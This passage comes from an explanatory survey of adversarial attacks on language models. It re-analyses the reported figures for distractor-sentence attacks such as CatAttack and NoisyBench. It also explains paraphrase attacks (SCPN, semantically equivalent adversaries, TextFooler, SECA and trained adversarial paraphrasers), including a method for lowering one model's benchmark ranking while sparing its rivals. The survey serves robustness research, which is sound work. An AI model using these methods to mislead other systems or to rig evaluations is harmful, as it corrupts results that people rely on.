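| The altered problem still means the same | about 68 (60% of 114) |
| R1's answer differs from the human solution | about 55 (80% of those 68) |

CatAttack found a valid failure of R1 for roughly 3% of the problems it started with. In the second-to-last step, about 40% of the altered problems had changed in meaning, despite the attacker's instructions and self-criticism. The Bangla set lost under 2% at its check, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because Al Nazi and colleagues checked every version they had made, while Rajeev and colleagues checked only those that two models had got "wrong". Invalid examples make up a larger share of the failures than of the whole set. Wang and Bansal had already seen signs of this effect.

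The 35% success rate against V3 also needs a baseline. V3 had up to 20 chances to make a mistake on each problem, and chance errors accumulate here as they did in the human score on AddSent. If V3 made random mistakes on 2% of tries, it would err at least once on $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, of the problems. The real figure would be lower if V3's mistakes are concentrated in a few hard problems. Giving V3 twenty tries at each unaltered problem would measure the baseline, but Rajeev and colleagues don't report doing so.

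From the successes they picked three sentences that don't depend on the problem and added each to 225 new problems. They tested R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. The table gives each model's error rate as a multiple of its rate on the original problems.

| Added text | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
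| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer, but R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%, or three more wrong answers per hundred problems. The abstract's best-known claim, that the sentence about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, doesn't match the table either. That sentence had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter.

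Even the rise from 1.5% to 4.5% is hard to interpret, because the combined score counts a problem as a failure if the model errs with any of the three sentences. That gives the model three chances to fail, while the baseline gives it one. Suppose the added sentences did nothing and each try carried an independent 1.5% chance of error. The share of problems with at least one error would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^3 \approx 4.4\%.$$

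For the smaller model, the same sum gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Errors are not fully independent, because a model can get the same hard problem wrong several times, so three harmless sentences would probably produce a combined error rate somewhat below 4.4%. The sentences may therefore have a real effect, but we can't determine its size from the combined score. The single rows are a fairer comparison. With the question about 175, R1's error rate doubled to about 3%, or roughly seven of the 225 problems instead of three or four.

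That question is also the least irrelevant of the three, because it suggests an answer. On a test problem about the length of a triangle's side, R1 correctly answered 61. With the question added, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, and chose 175 on the grounds that the problem had suggested it, as a student in an exam might.

The added sentences also made responses longer. Responses were more than 1.5 times their original length in 28% of cases for R1 and 26% for OpenAI's o1. Longer responses cost more for users who pay by the token, even when the answer is right. But response length varies between runs anyway, so these figures, too, should be compared with a second run of the original problem.

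A later version of the study, presented at the COLM 2025 conference, used 1,000 GSM8K problems and more models. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary on the site of the software company Weights & Biases, some models became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. The summary doesn't include absolute error rates, so the effect could be large or very small.

### Wrong documents and old conversations

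Nobody has to attack a system for irrelevant text to reach it. A search tool may return the wrong document, or an old conversation may still be in the prompt. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, imitated these situations in NoisyBench, which adds text to 11 existing test sets. These cover answering questions from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and the use of tools. Each example appears once in its clean form and once with each of three distractors:

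- **A random document** comes from an unrelated test set.
- **A random chat history** comes from a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
- **A hard negative** is a text that an LLM writes for the particular question, so that it looks relevant but doesn't help.

Lee and colleagues removed 2.7% of the data to get rid of distractors that accidentally helped, leaving 2,766 examples in each setting. In the next table, the first four columns of figures show simple averages of each model's 11 scores. The last column shows the drop Lee and colleagues report.

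| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative | Fall under hard negatives, ordinary average | Fall as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 29% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 60.8 | 54.2 | 26% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 | 25% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 21% | 30.3% |
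| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 54.4 | 53.8 | 40.5 | 36% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 | 36% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 45% | 80.6% |

The last two columns differ because Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean,

$$H = \frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{x_n}},$$

which is dominated by the lowest scores. The ordinary average of 99 and 1 is 50, while their harmonic mean is about 2.

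For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 10.2 on the clean version of a tool-use test that simulates a shop's customer service, and 0.8 with hard negatives. The score of 0.8 adds $1/0.8 = 1.25$ to the harmonic mean's denominator, while the other ten scores together add 0.49. The harmonic mean therefore falls from 32.4 to 6.3, the reported 80.6% drop. Without that test, it would fall from 41.5 to 20.3, or 51%. The abstract's "up to 80%" thus comes from the weakest model on the list, and mostly from a single test on which it already scored poorly in the clean version.

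Hard negatives still took more than a fifth of the ordinary average away from every model, so the main finding holds up. What varies is where each model loses its points:

| Clean → hard negative | Multi-document questions (MultihopRAG) | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Social bias (BBQ) | Shop customer service (TauBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.7 → 83.2 | 94.0 → 60.5 | 74.8 → 25.2 |
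| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 76.0 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 33.7 | 63.9 → 26.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 → 72.4 | 93.0 → 90.0 | 93.0 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 25.4 |

Distractors barely lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition maths but wipe out most of its score on the multi-document questions. The pattern is reversed for DeepSeek-R1-0528. An average over the 11 tests is therefore a poor guide to either model's result on any one of them.

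Lee and colleagues also conclude that random, harmless text is enough to make a model misaligned. They cite drops on the social-bias test from 94.0 to 60.5 and from 93.0 to 33.7, but in their table the lower scores are those with hard negatives. A random document lowered the two models' scores only to 90.0 and 87.0. The table has better support for the claim in the results on questions that probe for a survival instinct, where a random chat history lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

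A model that could plan over several steps and call a retriever or a calculator beat the plain model on clean inputs but did worse than it with any of the three distractors. Lee and colleagues think such a system treats everything in its context as evidence, so a wrong idea from one step carries into the next, and a misguided search brings in more irrelevant text.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

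Results from NoisyBench and the Bangla tests seem to conflict on whether longer reasoning helps models resist distractors. On NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues found that, with distractors present, accuracy falls as a model's reasoning gets longer, which they call inverse scaling. In the Bangla tests, Al Nazi and colleagues found that the models with the longest reasoning resist distractors best.

Both results can be right, because one compares longer and shorter reasoning and the other compares different models. For example, a reasoning model might solve 72 of 80 easy problems using short reasoning and 8 of 20 hard ones using long reasoning. Its short answers are right 90% of the time and its long ones 40%, so longer reasoning is associated with lower accuracy. But the model still solves 80 of the 100 problems, while one that answers immediately might solve 60.

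The Bangla results show the same pattern. With distractors, Qwen 3 8B's average output on MGSM rose from 2,074 to 3,662 tokens while its accuracy fell by 17.5 points. Models write more when they have trouble with a problem, so the longer output may be a result of the trouble rather than its cause.

Neither study establishes whether reasoning itself protects a model. Qwen 3 differs from Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 in much more than the length of its answers, so its smaller losses could come from other parts of its training. A direct test would run one model on the same problems with several limits on reasoning length.

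Results on logic puzzles also don't fit a simple rule. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes a test in which models must follow a four-step deduction as the number of irrelevant rules in the prompt grows. Most of the open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) held steady up to 32 irrelevant rules. Three of them, phi-4-reasoning-plus, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-9B, still solved every puzzle with 128. DeepSeek-R1 14B, also a reasoning model, fell to 65% accuracy with 64.

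### What makes a distractor work

An irrelevant sentence lengthens the prompt and adds something the model could mistake for part of the problem. *QMFOL* (2026) separates these two effects using logic puzzles with up to 20 distractor rules. It also tested Qwen3-32B, the model the distractors affected most, on the puzzles with 600 tokens of plain filler instead of the extra rules. The filler had very little effect, so most of the drop in performance came from the content of the rules rather than the added length.

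In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) directly varied how closely the irrelevant text resembles the question. Their prompts contain several problems of one type and tell the model which one to answer. They tested five open-weight models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters. Adding more problems did little harm in arithmetic and in questions that require following a chain of facts. It did more harm in analogy puzzles, where the model has to infer a hidden rule from examples, because each extra puzzle contains examples of a different rule.

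They then kept the number of extra problems fixed and made them more like the target. Accuracy fell in arithmetic and especially in the analogies, but not in the chains of facts, where the question names the things it is about and those names are enough to find the right chain. This fits Jia and Liang's 2017 results. It also fits the result for the sentence about cats, which contains nothing that could enter a calculation and had no effect on R1.

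Reordering the relevant text can reduce accuracy more than adding to it. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled together the sentences of the arithmetic problems in a prompt, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although every fact was still there.

The individual problem seems to matter too. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests whether a reasoning model's correct answer survives a change to the problem. When two of the four open models had results for the same problem, those results agreed in all 20 pairs. If that holds more widely, someone building adversarial examples should look for fragile problems as well as clever sentences. But the sample is tiny, and a contradictory premise, a much harsher edit than an irrelevant sentence, decided most of those results.

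### Models from 2026

The strongest models in these tests are less affected by distractors. In *QMFOL* (June 2026), the performance of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort and DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode fell less than that of the other models as distractor rules accumulated.

Factual recall looks more fragile than logic. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) tests models on facts about public companies, first with no context and then with irrelevant context, and measures the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. For GPT-5, that share was 50%, give or take 17 points, in a group of questions where its baseline accuracy was about 58%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 66%, 15% and 57% in groups where baseline accuracy was about 25%, 38% and 51%, respectively. This variation suggests that the measure is noisy. A model that gets a quarter of the questions right is often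 guessing, and some lucky guesses would change on a second try even without added text. The measure also leaves out wrong guesses that would become correct, because it only tracks answers that were correct at first.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report, describes a similar weakness in a base model published in November 2026. Adding documents that didn't contain the answer lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30–40%, and training on examples with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. A base model has not had the training that turns it into an assistant, so the 30–40% drop is weak evidence about the chatbots people use.

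No published test of irrelevant text appears to cover the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The nearest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of questions that people find easy. At its highest effort setting, Gemini 4 Neon answered 96.8% of them correctly on a single try, but only 85.8% consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Even the newest models therefore make occasional mistakes on easy questions, but the exam doesn't isolate irrelevant sentences as a cause, so it doesn't measure how often a detail like the five small cookies would mislead Gemini 4.

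## How are paraphrases generated that change a model's answer?

A paraphrase changes the words that carry the meaning, so the builder has to check all of the new wording, whereas with a distractor sentence, only the addition needs checking. Making paraphrases in bulk takes a source of rewordings, a test of whether each one keeps the original meaning, and a way to find those that the target model gets wrong. Researchers used machine translation to produce the rewordings in 2018 and were using language models by 2025.

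### Rewriting a sentence to fit a grammatical pattern

Back-translation, which translates a sentence into another language and back, usually keeps the meaning and changes a few words, but it often keeps the sentence structure too. To produce paraphrases with a different structure, *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduces SCPN, a system that rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern.

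To learn this, a network needs millions of sentences rewritten to known patterns, and no such collection existed. Iyyer and colleagues made one in three steps:

1. They started from PARANMT-50M, a set of over 50 million sentence pairs. Its makers took a collection of English sentences with Czech translations, machine-translated the Czech back into English, and paired the result with the original English. In an example from Cavallo and Ragavan (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in NLP*, "Despite being scared of flying" comes back as "Although I was afraid of flying".
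2. They ran a parser, a program that labels the grammatical parts of a sentence, over both sides of each pair. The two parses show what change of structure the translation happened to make.
3. They trained an encoder-decoder, a network that reads one sequence and writes another, to produce the second sentence from the first sentence and the second one's parse. They also trained it on the pairs in reverse, so that it wouldn't pick up only the translation system's habits.

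A full parse is awkward to write by hand. Even the parse of "She drove home." has a noun phrase containing a pronoun, a verb phrase containing a past-tense verb and another noun phrase, and the full stop. Iyyer and colleagues wanted users to supply only a template, the top two levels of the parse, which here is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. When they gave SCPN only a template, it often lost the meaning and wrote short, formulaic sentences. So they trained a second network to expand the template into a full parse that suits the input sentence, and gave that parse to SCPN.

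The attack draws ten templates at random from the 20 most common and rewrites the input to fit each. Some templates don't suit some sentences. For example, a question template turned "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" A filter removes outputs that share too few words with the original or score too low on similarity in meaning. The attack has "broken" an example if the target model classified the original correctly and at least one paraphrase incorrectly. Rewriting the film review "Doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this American drama" as "American drama doesn't get any more meaty and muscular than this" switched the classifier's prediction from positive to negative.

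Iyyer and colleagues attacked LSTMs, an older type of neural network, trained on two tasks. The first was judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative (the SST data set). The second was natural language inference on short, simple sentences (SICK), where the attack rewrote only the first sentence of each pair. For comparison, they also tried the ten most probable outputs of ordinary back-translation.

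| | Held-out examples broken, SCPN | Held-out examples broken, back-translation | Label still correct, SCPN | Label still correct, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 41.8% | 20.2% | 77.1% | 68.1% |
| Inference (SICK) | 33.8% | 20.4% | 77.7% | 81.0% |

The first two columns count all held-out examples, including those the model already got wrong. The film-review model scored 83.1% on its test set, so if it did about as well on the held-out reviews, SCPN broke roughly half of those the model had got right. Both methods had ten tries per example, so the comparison is fair, but a single rewording would break fewer. For the last two columns, three crowdworkers labelled each of 100 adversarial examples per method.

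Iyyer and colleagues also had crowdworkers rate paraphrases of ordinary sentences, using only pairs whose structure had changed. The crowdworkers rated 62.3% of SCPN's outputs as grammatical paraphrases, 19.3% as ungrammatical paraphrases and 18.3% as not paraphrases. The figures for back-translation were 65.0%, 17.3% and 17.7%, so controlling the structure barely reduced quality. The control is only partial, though, since the output matched the requested template 51.6% of the time.

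### A score for sameness of meaning

SCPN's filter relies on word overlap and sentence vectors. *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses the translation models themselves to score paraphrases, so that unnatural English is penalised too. The method translates a sentence $x$ into Portuguese and French, then computes how probable the candidate $x'$ is as a translation back into English. This gives $P(x' \mid x)$, which is high only if $x'$ keeps the meaning of $x$ and is plausible English.

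This probability can't be compared between sentences, because the probabilities of all possible translations have to add up to one. If there are many good ways to say something, each gets a small share. Ribeiro and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the probability that the sentence comes back unchanged:

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose two candidate paraphrases each have a probability of 0.0003. The first rewords a sentence that has many natural variants, so the paraphrase model returns the original unchanged with a probability of 0.01. The candidate's score is $0.0003/0.01 = 0.03$. The second rewords a sentence that has one obvious form, which the model returns unchanged with a probability of 0.6, so its score is $0.0003/0.6 = 0.0005$. The second candidate scores lower because it is a much worse paraphrase than the best available. The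 score is capped at 1 for cases where a rewording is more probable than the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowdworkers which candidates meant the same as the original, and set the cut-off at 0.0008, the score that best separated those candidates from the rest. The first candidate above passes and the second fails. The cut-off accepts paraphrases up to 1,250 times less probable than the original, but a few changes can make that much difference because a sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. Three changes that each make the sentence ten times less probable give a score of 0.001, which passes, while a fourth would lower it to 0.0001, which fails.

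The attack generates paraphrases, sends them to the target model, and stops when the answer changes or the scores drop below the cut-off. It needs only the model's final answers. Ribeiro and colleagues call a successful paraphrase a semantically equivalent adversary. For example, one model given a photo answered "pink" to "What color is the tray?" but "green" to "What colour is the tray?"

### From single cases to replacement rules

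A developer who gets thousands of these cases won't read them all and may not see what they have in common, so Ribeiro and colleagues turn them into search-and-replace rules. If "What color is it?" became "Which color is it?", the smallest rule that explains the change is "What" → "Which". The method also proposes longer rules that include the neighbouring word ("What color" → "Which color") or its part of speech ("What [noun]" → "Which [noun]"). Similarly, a change from "What is" to "What's" gives a rule that contracts "is" after any question word of that type.

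The next step is to apply each rule to all the sentences it fits and keep it only if at least 90% of the resulting sentences pass the cut-off for equivalence. The rule "What" → "Which" fails because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?", but a version that applies only when a noun follows "What" passes.

Hundreds of rules may be left, many of them near-duplicates. If a person has time to look at $B$ rules, the method looks for the set $R$ that maximises

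$$\sum_{x} \max_{r \in R} \; S\big(x, r(x)\big)\,\mathrm{SEA}\big(x, r(x)\big),$$

where $r(x)$ is the sentence after applying rule $r$, and SEA is 1 if the new sentence is equivalent and changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, each sentence counts once, however many rules break it.

Finding the best possible set of rules is too slow, so the method picks greedily, each time adding the rule that increases the sum most. Suppose rule A breaks questions 1 to 4, rule B breaks 1 to 3, and rule C breaks 5 and 6, all with a score of 1. The method picks A first, which adds 4 to the sum. B would then add nothing because A already covers its questions, so the method picks C next, which adds 2. Picking by the number of broken questions alone would have chosen A and B, and the developer would have seen the same fault twice. For sums of this kind, greedy selection is guaranteed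 to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a film-review classifier, a model that answers questions about pictures, and BiDAF, the reading system that AddSent also attacked. The last column gives the share of the model's correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | Rule | Example | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (BiDAF) | "?" → "??" | "How long is the Rhine??" | 3% |
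| Reading (BiDAF) | "What [verb]" → "So what [verb]" | "So what was Gandhi's work called?" | 2% |
| Reading (BiDAF) | "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]" | "Which health problem did Tesla have?" | 1% |
| Picture questions | "What [noun]" → "Which [noun]" | "Which kind of floor is it?" | 3.9% |
| Picture questions | "color" → "colour" | "What colour is the jet?" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "is" → "was" | "Ray Charles was legendary" | 4% |
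| Film reviews | "movie" → "film" | "This is not film making" | 2% |

Each rule affects few answers, but four rules together flipped over 10% of the picture model's correct answers. A rule can also help explain the fault. The picture model's training data contained no questions beginning with "Which", and Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the model has trouble with "colour" because the question writers were American. They later removed most of these faults by retraining on reworded examples.

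### How the method compares with people

In a first study, Ribeiro and colleagues took 100 examples that each model had answered correctly. Three crowdworkers per example had ten tries to reword it so that the answer changed, and saw the model's response each time. In another condition, workers instead picked the closest paraphrase from the method's top five. At least ten other people then rated how close each result was to the original. The figures below are the share of 300 attempts that changed the answer and that raters accepted as equivalent.

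| Who produced the rewording | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A crowdworker | 34% | 25% |
| The method, using its top-scoring candidate | 36% | 26% |
| The method, with a crowdworker choosing from its top five | 45% | 33% |

The method alone does about as well as a person. Having a person choose from the method's top five paraphrases works better than either alone, because the best paraphrase is often in the top five but not first. People and the method also find different kinds of paraphrase. On the picture questions, the method's successful edits changed about 6 characters on average, compared with about 18 for people's. Crowdworkers turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?", a kind of restructuring that the translation-based score doesn't rank highly.

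The gap is wider for rules. In a second study, 26 students, graduates and professors with training in machine learning or NLP tried to write up to ten rules that would flip as many answers as possible. They then reviewed 20 of the method's rules and accepted those they thought preserved meaning. Their own rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers on the picture questions and 3.3% on the film reviews, while the rules they accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Writing rules took them 17 minutes for the picture questions and 13 for the film reviews, while checking the method's rules took 10 and 5.

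The comparison somewhat favours the program, which can test every candidate on the whole data set, while a person with fifteen minutes can't. The method also needed the experts to screen its rules. On the picture questions, they accepted fewer than 9 of the 20 rules on average, although all 20 had passed the 90% filter. The filter uses the same translation score that was used to generate the rules, so it misses the same errors. For example, it allowed "on" → "in", which improves "What is on the background?" but turns "What is on?" into "What is in?", a different question.

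### Swapping one word at a time

TextFooler, the synonym attack that Shao and colleagues compared with AdvExpander, makes a narrower kind of edit. It replaces individual words until the label changes and leaves the rest of the sentence as it is (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2020, *Is BERT Really Robust?*). The attack needs the model's confidence in each label, but not its weights.

It begins by finding the words that matter most to the model. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$ falls. If $X$ is the text and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$, the importance of $w$ is

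$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the rise in the new label's confidence is added to the word's importance. Suppose a model calls a review negative with 90% confidence. If deleting "contrived" lowers that to 60%, the word's importance is 0.3. If deleting "estranged" lowers it to 40%, the label changes to positive, whose confidence rises from 10% to 60%. The importance of "estranged" is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

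TextFooler goes through the words in order of importance, leaving out function words such as "the", and treats each one as follows:

1. It collects up to 50 words whose vectors are closest to the original's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.)
2. It drops any candidate with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text, and drops those for which a sentence encoder, a network that turns whole sentences into vectors, finds too little similarity.
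4. It queries the target model with the rest. If any of them changes the label, it returns the one most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the word that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

TextFooler uses word vectors built specifically so that a word's nearest neighbours are synonyms. GloVe's nearest neighbours can differ in meaning, and AddSent used them to change a question's meaning.

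In one film review, "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" became "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." An LSTM classified the original as negative and the new version as positive. The next table shows the results for BERT, a much stronger pretrained model, on 1,000 test examples from each set.

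| Data set | Average length, words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| News topics (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Much of the attack's effect comes from ranking the words. When Jin and colleagues instead replaced the same number of words chosen at random, BERT's accuracy after the attack was 68.3% on the single-sentence reviews, 80.8% on the news and 59.2% on SNLI. The adversarial examples are also fairly specific to the model they target. The two other models still classified about 85% of the full-length reviews that fooled BERT correctly, although the SNLI examples transferred better.

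Word swaps can be so effective because they allow a guided search. The text always has the same slots in the same order, so the attack can measure the effect of each replacement, keep the ones that help, and continue with the next word. SCPN generates whole sentences without information about which parts cause the model to make mistakes, so each of its ten templates is a separate guess. However, word swaps cannot produce a sentence like "What is the blue van's location?", and several in a row can gradually change the original meaning. In Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, the sentence encoder compares each new version with the previous one, although in their prose they describe comparing it with the original. If the pseudocode is right, every version can pass this check while the total change in meaning grows.

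Some results are also clumsy, as when "The boys are in band uniforms" was changed to "The boys are in band garment". When Jin and colleagues checked, people still gave 92% of the altered single-sentence reviews the same label as the original.

### Asking a language model for rewordings

Similarity thresholds like TextFooler's can accept a question whose answer has changed and reject a true paraphrase, as *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a maths question. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is almost identical, by most measures of similarity, to the same question with 3p, but the answers are different. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" looks quite different from the first question but has the same answer. A language model can write such a paraphrase and also judge whether the meaning has survived.

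SECA uses one language model for each of those jobs. It attacks multiple-choice questions, and aims to make the target model choose a particular wrong option, normally the one it already considers most likely after the right answer. Each round works like this:

1. GPT-4.1-Nano, a cheap and fast model, writes several rewordings of each of the current candidates. The instructions vary at random, because otherwise the rewordings come out too much alike.
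2. The target model reads each rewording, and SECA records how probable the wrong option has become. Only rewordings that beat the best one so far go on.
3. GPT-4.1-Mini, a stronger and more expensive model, compares each of these with the original question. The two must imply each other, the rewording must add nothing and leave out nothing essential, and the meaning and the correct answer must be the same. Failing any of these is enough for rejection.
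4. The most damaging candidates go into the next round, until the wrong option is probable enough or the rounds run out.

The search is guided, as in TextFooler, but each step can restructure the whole sentence. The checker compares every paraphrase with the original question, so small changes can't add up unnoticed. It also has the correct answer, which makes checking easier.

Liang, Peng and colleagues tested SECA on 347 questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, that all their target models had answered correctly. These were small or fairly cheap models such as Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-Mini. SECA succeeded more often than a gradient-based search that produces gibberish, and its rewordings almost always kept the original meaning. The successful rewordings tended to be wordier and more varied in vocabulary.

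Like TextFooler, SECA needs the target's probabilities. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adapts SECA to open-ended questions and to models that return only text. Another language model gives the target's answer a whole-number score for how severe its hallucination is, and the search keeps the highest-scoring rewording.

Other methods combine both kinds of check. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026), each rewrite has to pass two similarity thresholds from different networks, a GPT-4o check that the core claim is unchanged, and a check of grammar and readability. Human annotators agreed perfectly on which rewrites were coherent. They agreed less on which were equivalent to the original, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.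 Because people don't fully agree on what counts as the same meaning, nobody can show that an automatic checker gets it exactly right.

### Training a model to write them

SECA starts a new search for every question. The alternative is to train a paraphraser to produce damaging rewordings directly. *A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, does this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. The paraphraser received a reward for misleading a sentiment classifier, unless its text failed any of several automatic checks. For the same amount of computing, it succeeded much more often than word-swapping attacks. But the checks can miss errors. One successful attack reworded a sentence about sales falling from EUR 59.9 million as "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million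 from EUR 59."

Someone could also train a paraphraser to lower one particular model's ranking. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* describes a paraphraser that rewrote 285 MMLU questions and learned to prefer versions that misled Qwen2.5-7B but did not change two competitors' answers. Picking the best rewordings from the untrained paraphraser lowered Qwen's accuracy from 0.81 to 0.75. After three rounds of training, it was 0.71. In the second round, Qwen's accuracy was 0.72, while one competitor had lost one percentage point and the other had lost four.

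In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reword factual questions. In the first of two training stages, the model writes a group of paraphrases for each question, and DeepSeek-V3 judges whether each one keeps the meaning. Paraphrases that change the meaning get a reward of zero. The others get a reward $R_{\text{consis}}$ for keeping the meaning, plus a bonus $R_{\text{div}}$ for differing from the rest of the group. The bonus is there because the easiest way to keep the meaning is to copy the question.

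The second stage brings in a model that answers the questions, also Qwen2.5-3B. DeepSeek-V3 rates its answer 0 if it is right, and 1 or 2 depending on how wrong it is. With this rating as $R_{\text{halluc}}$, and $\lambda$ as the weight of the bonus, the reward for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning is

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{consis}} + \lambda R_{\text{div}} + R_{\text{halluc}} & \text{if } R_{\text{halluc}} > 0, \\ 0 & \text{if } R_{\text{halluc}} = 0. \end{cases}$$

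In the second stage, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but doesn't mislead the answering model gets no reward. If training had started with this rule, almost every attempt would have scored zero and the paraphraser would have had little to learn from, so the first stage raises the share of usable paraphrases. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 64.7% of the untrained model's paraphrases kept the meaning, compared with 80.4% after the first stage and 87.5% after both. However, these figures use the same definition of consistency as the training reward, so the paraphraser may partly have learned what the judge accepts.

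The next table covers SimpleQuestions, which supplied the training data. The last two columns count only questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, and only paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 classified as equivalent.

| Answering model | Correct on the original question | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% |
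| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.1% | 34.6% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |

Only the first model in the table took part in the training, but the paraphrases transfer well to the others. GPT-5 is much steadier than the other models, and its error rates after one paraphrase were 8.3% and 6.2% on the two other sets of questions. Some of the failures, particularly in the upper rows, probably occurred because the original correct answer was a lucky guess that would have changed without any rewording.

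If GPT-5's errors were independent, a 9.9% error rate would lead it to get about 41% of questions wrong at least once over five paraphrases. The actual figure is 26%, which suggests that it fails repeatedly on some questions but answers most correctly however they are worded.

### How much the instruction to attack adds

Measuring what an attack adds beyond rewording requires comparing it with paraphrases that aren't meant to mislead. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, did this with a classifier that labels personal stories as true or invented. People are barely better than chance at this task, so readers can't check the label from the text. The correct label depends on whether the events happened, so rewording the story doesn't change it.

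The classifier labelled 78% of its test stories correctly, and the attackers rewrote only stories it had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. The attackers were volunteers and a language model, Llama 3.3. Both received the same instructions, up to ten attempts per story, and the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. Independent raters then judged how well the rewrites fitted a summary of the original story, and Pfründer and colleagues dropped the 70 worst-rated human rewrites.

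| Task | People succeeded | Llama 3.3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make an invented story look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |

In the control condition, Llama 3.3 was asked once for a plain paraphrase, with no mention of lies or classifiers. These paraphrases made 35.4% of the invented stories look true to the classifier. When Llama was told to mislead, its first attempts succeeded 53.8% of the time, so plain paraphrasing achieved about two-thirds of that rate without any adversarial intent. Anyone who has a chatbot tidy up an invented story may therefore get it past this classifier by accident.

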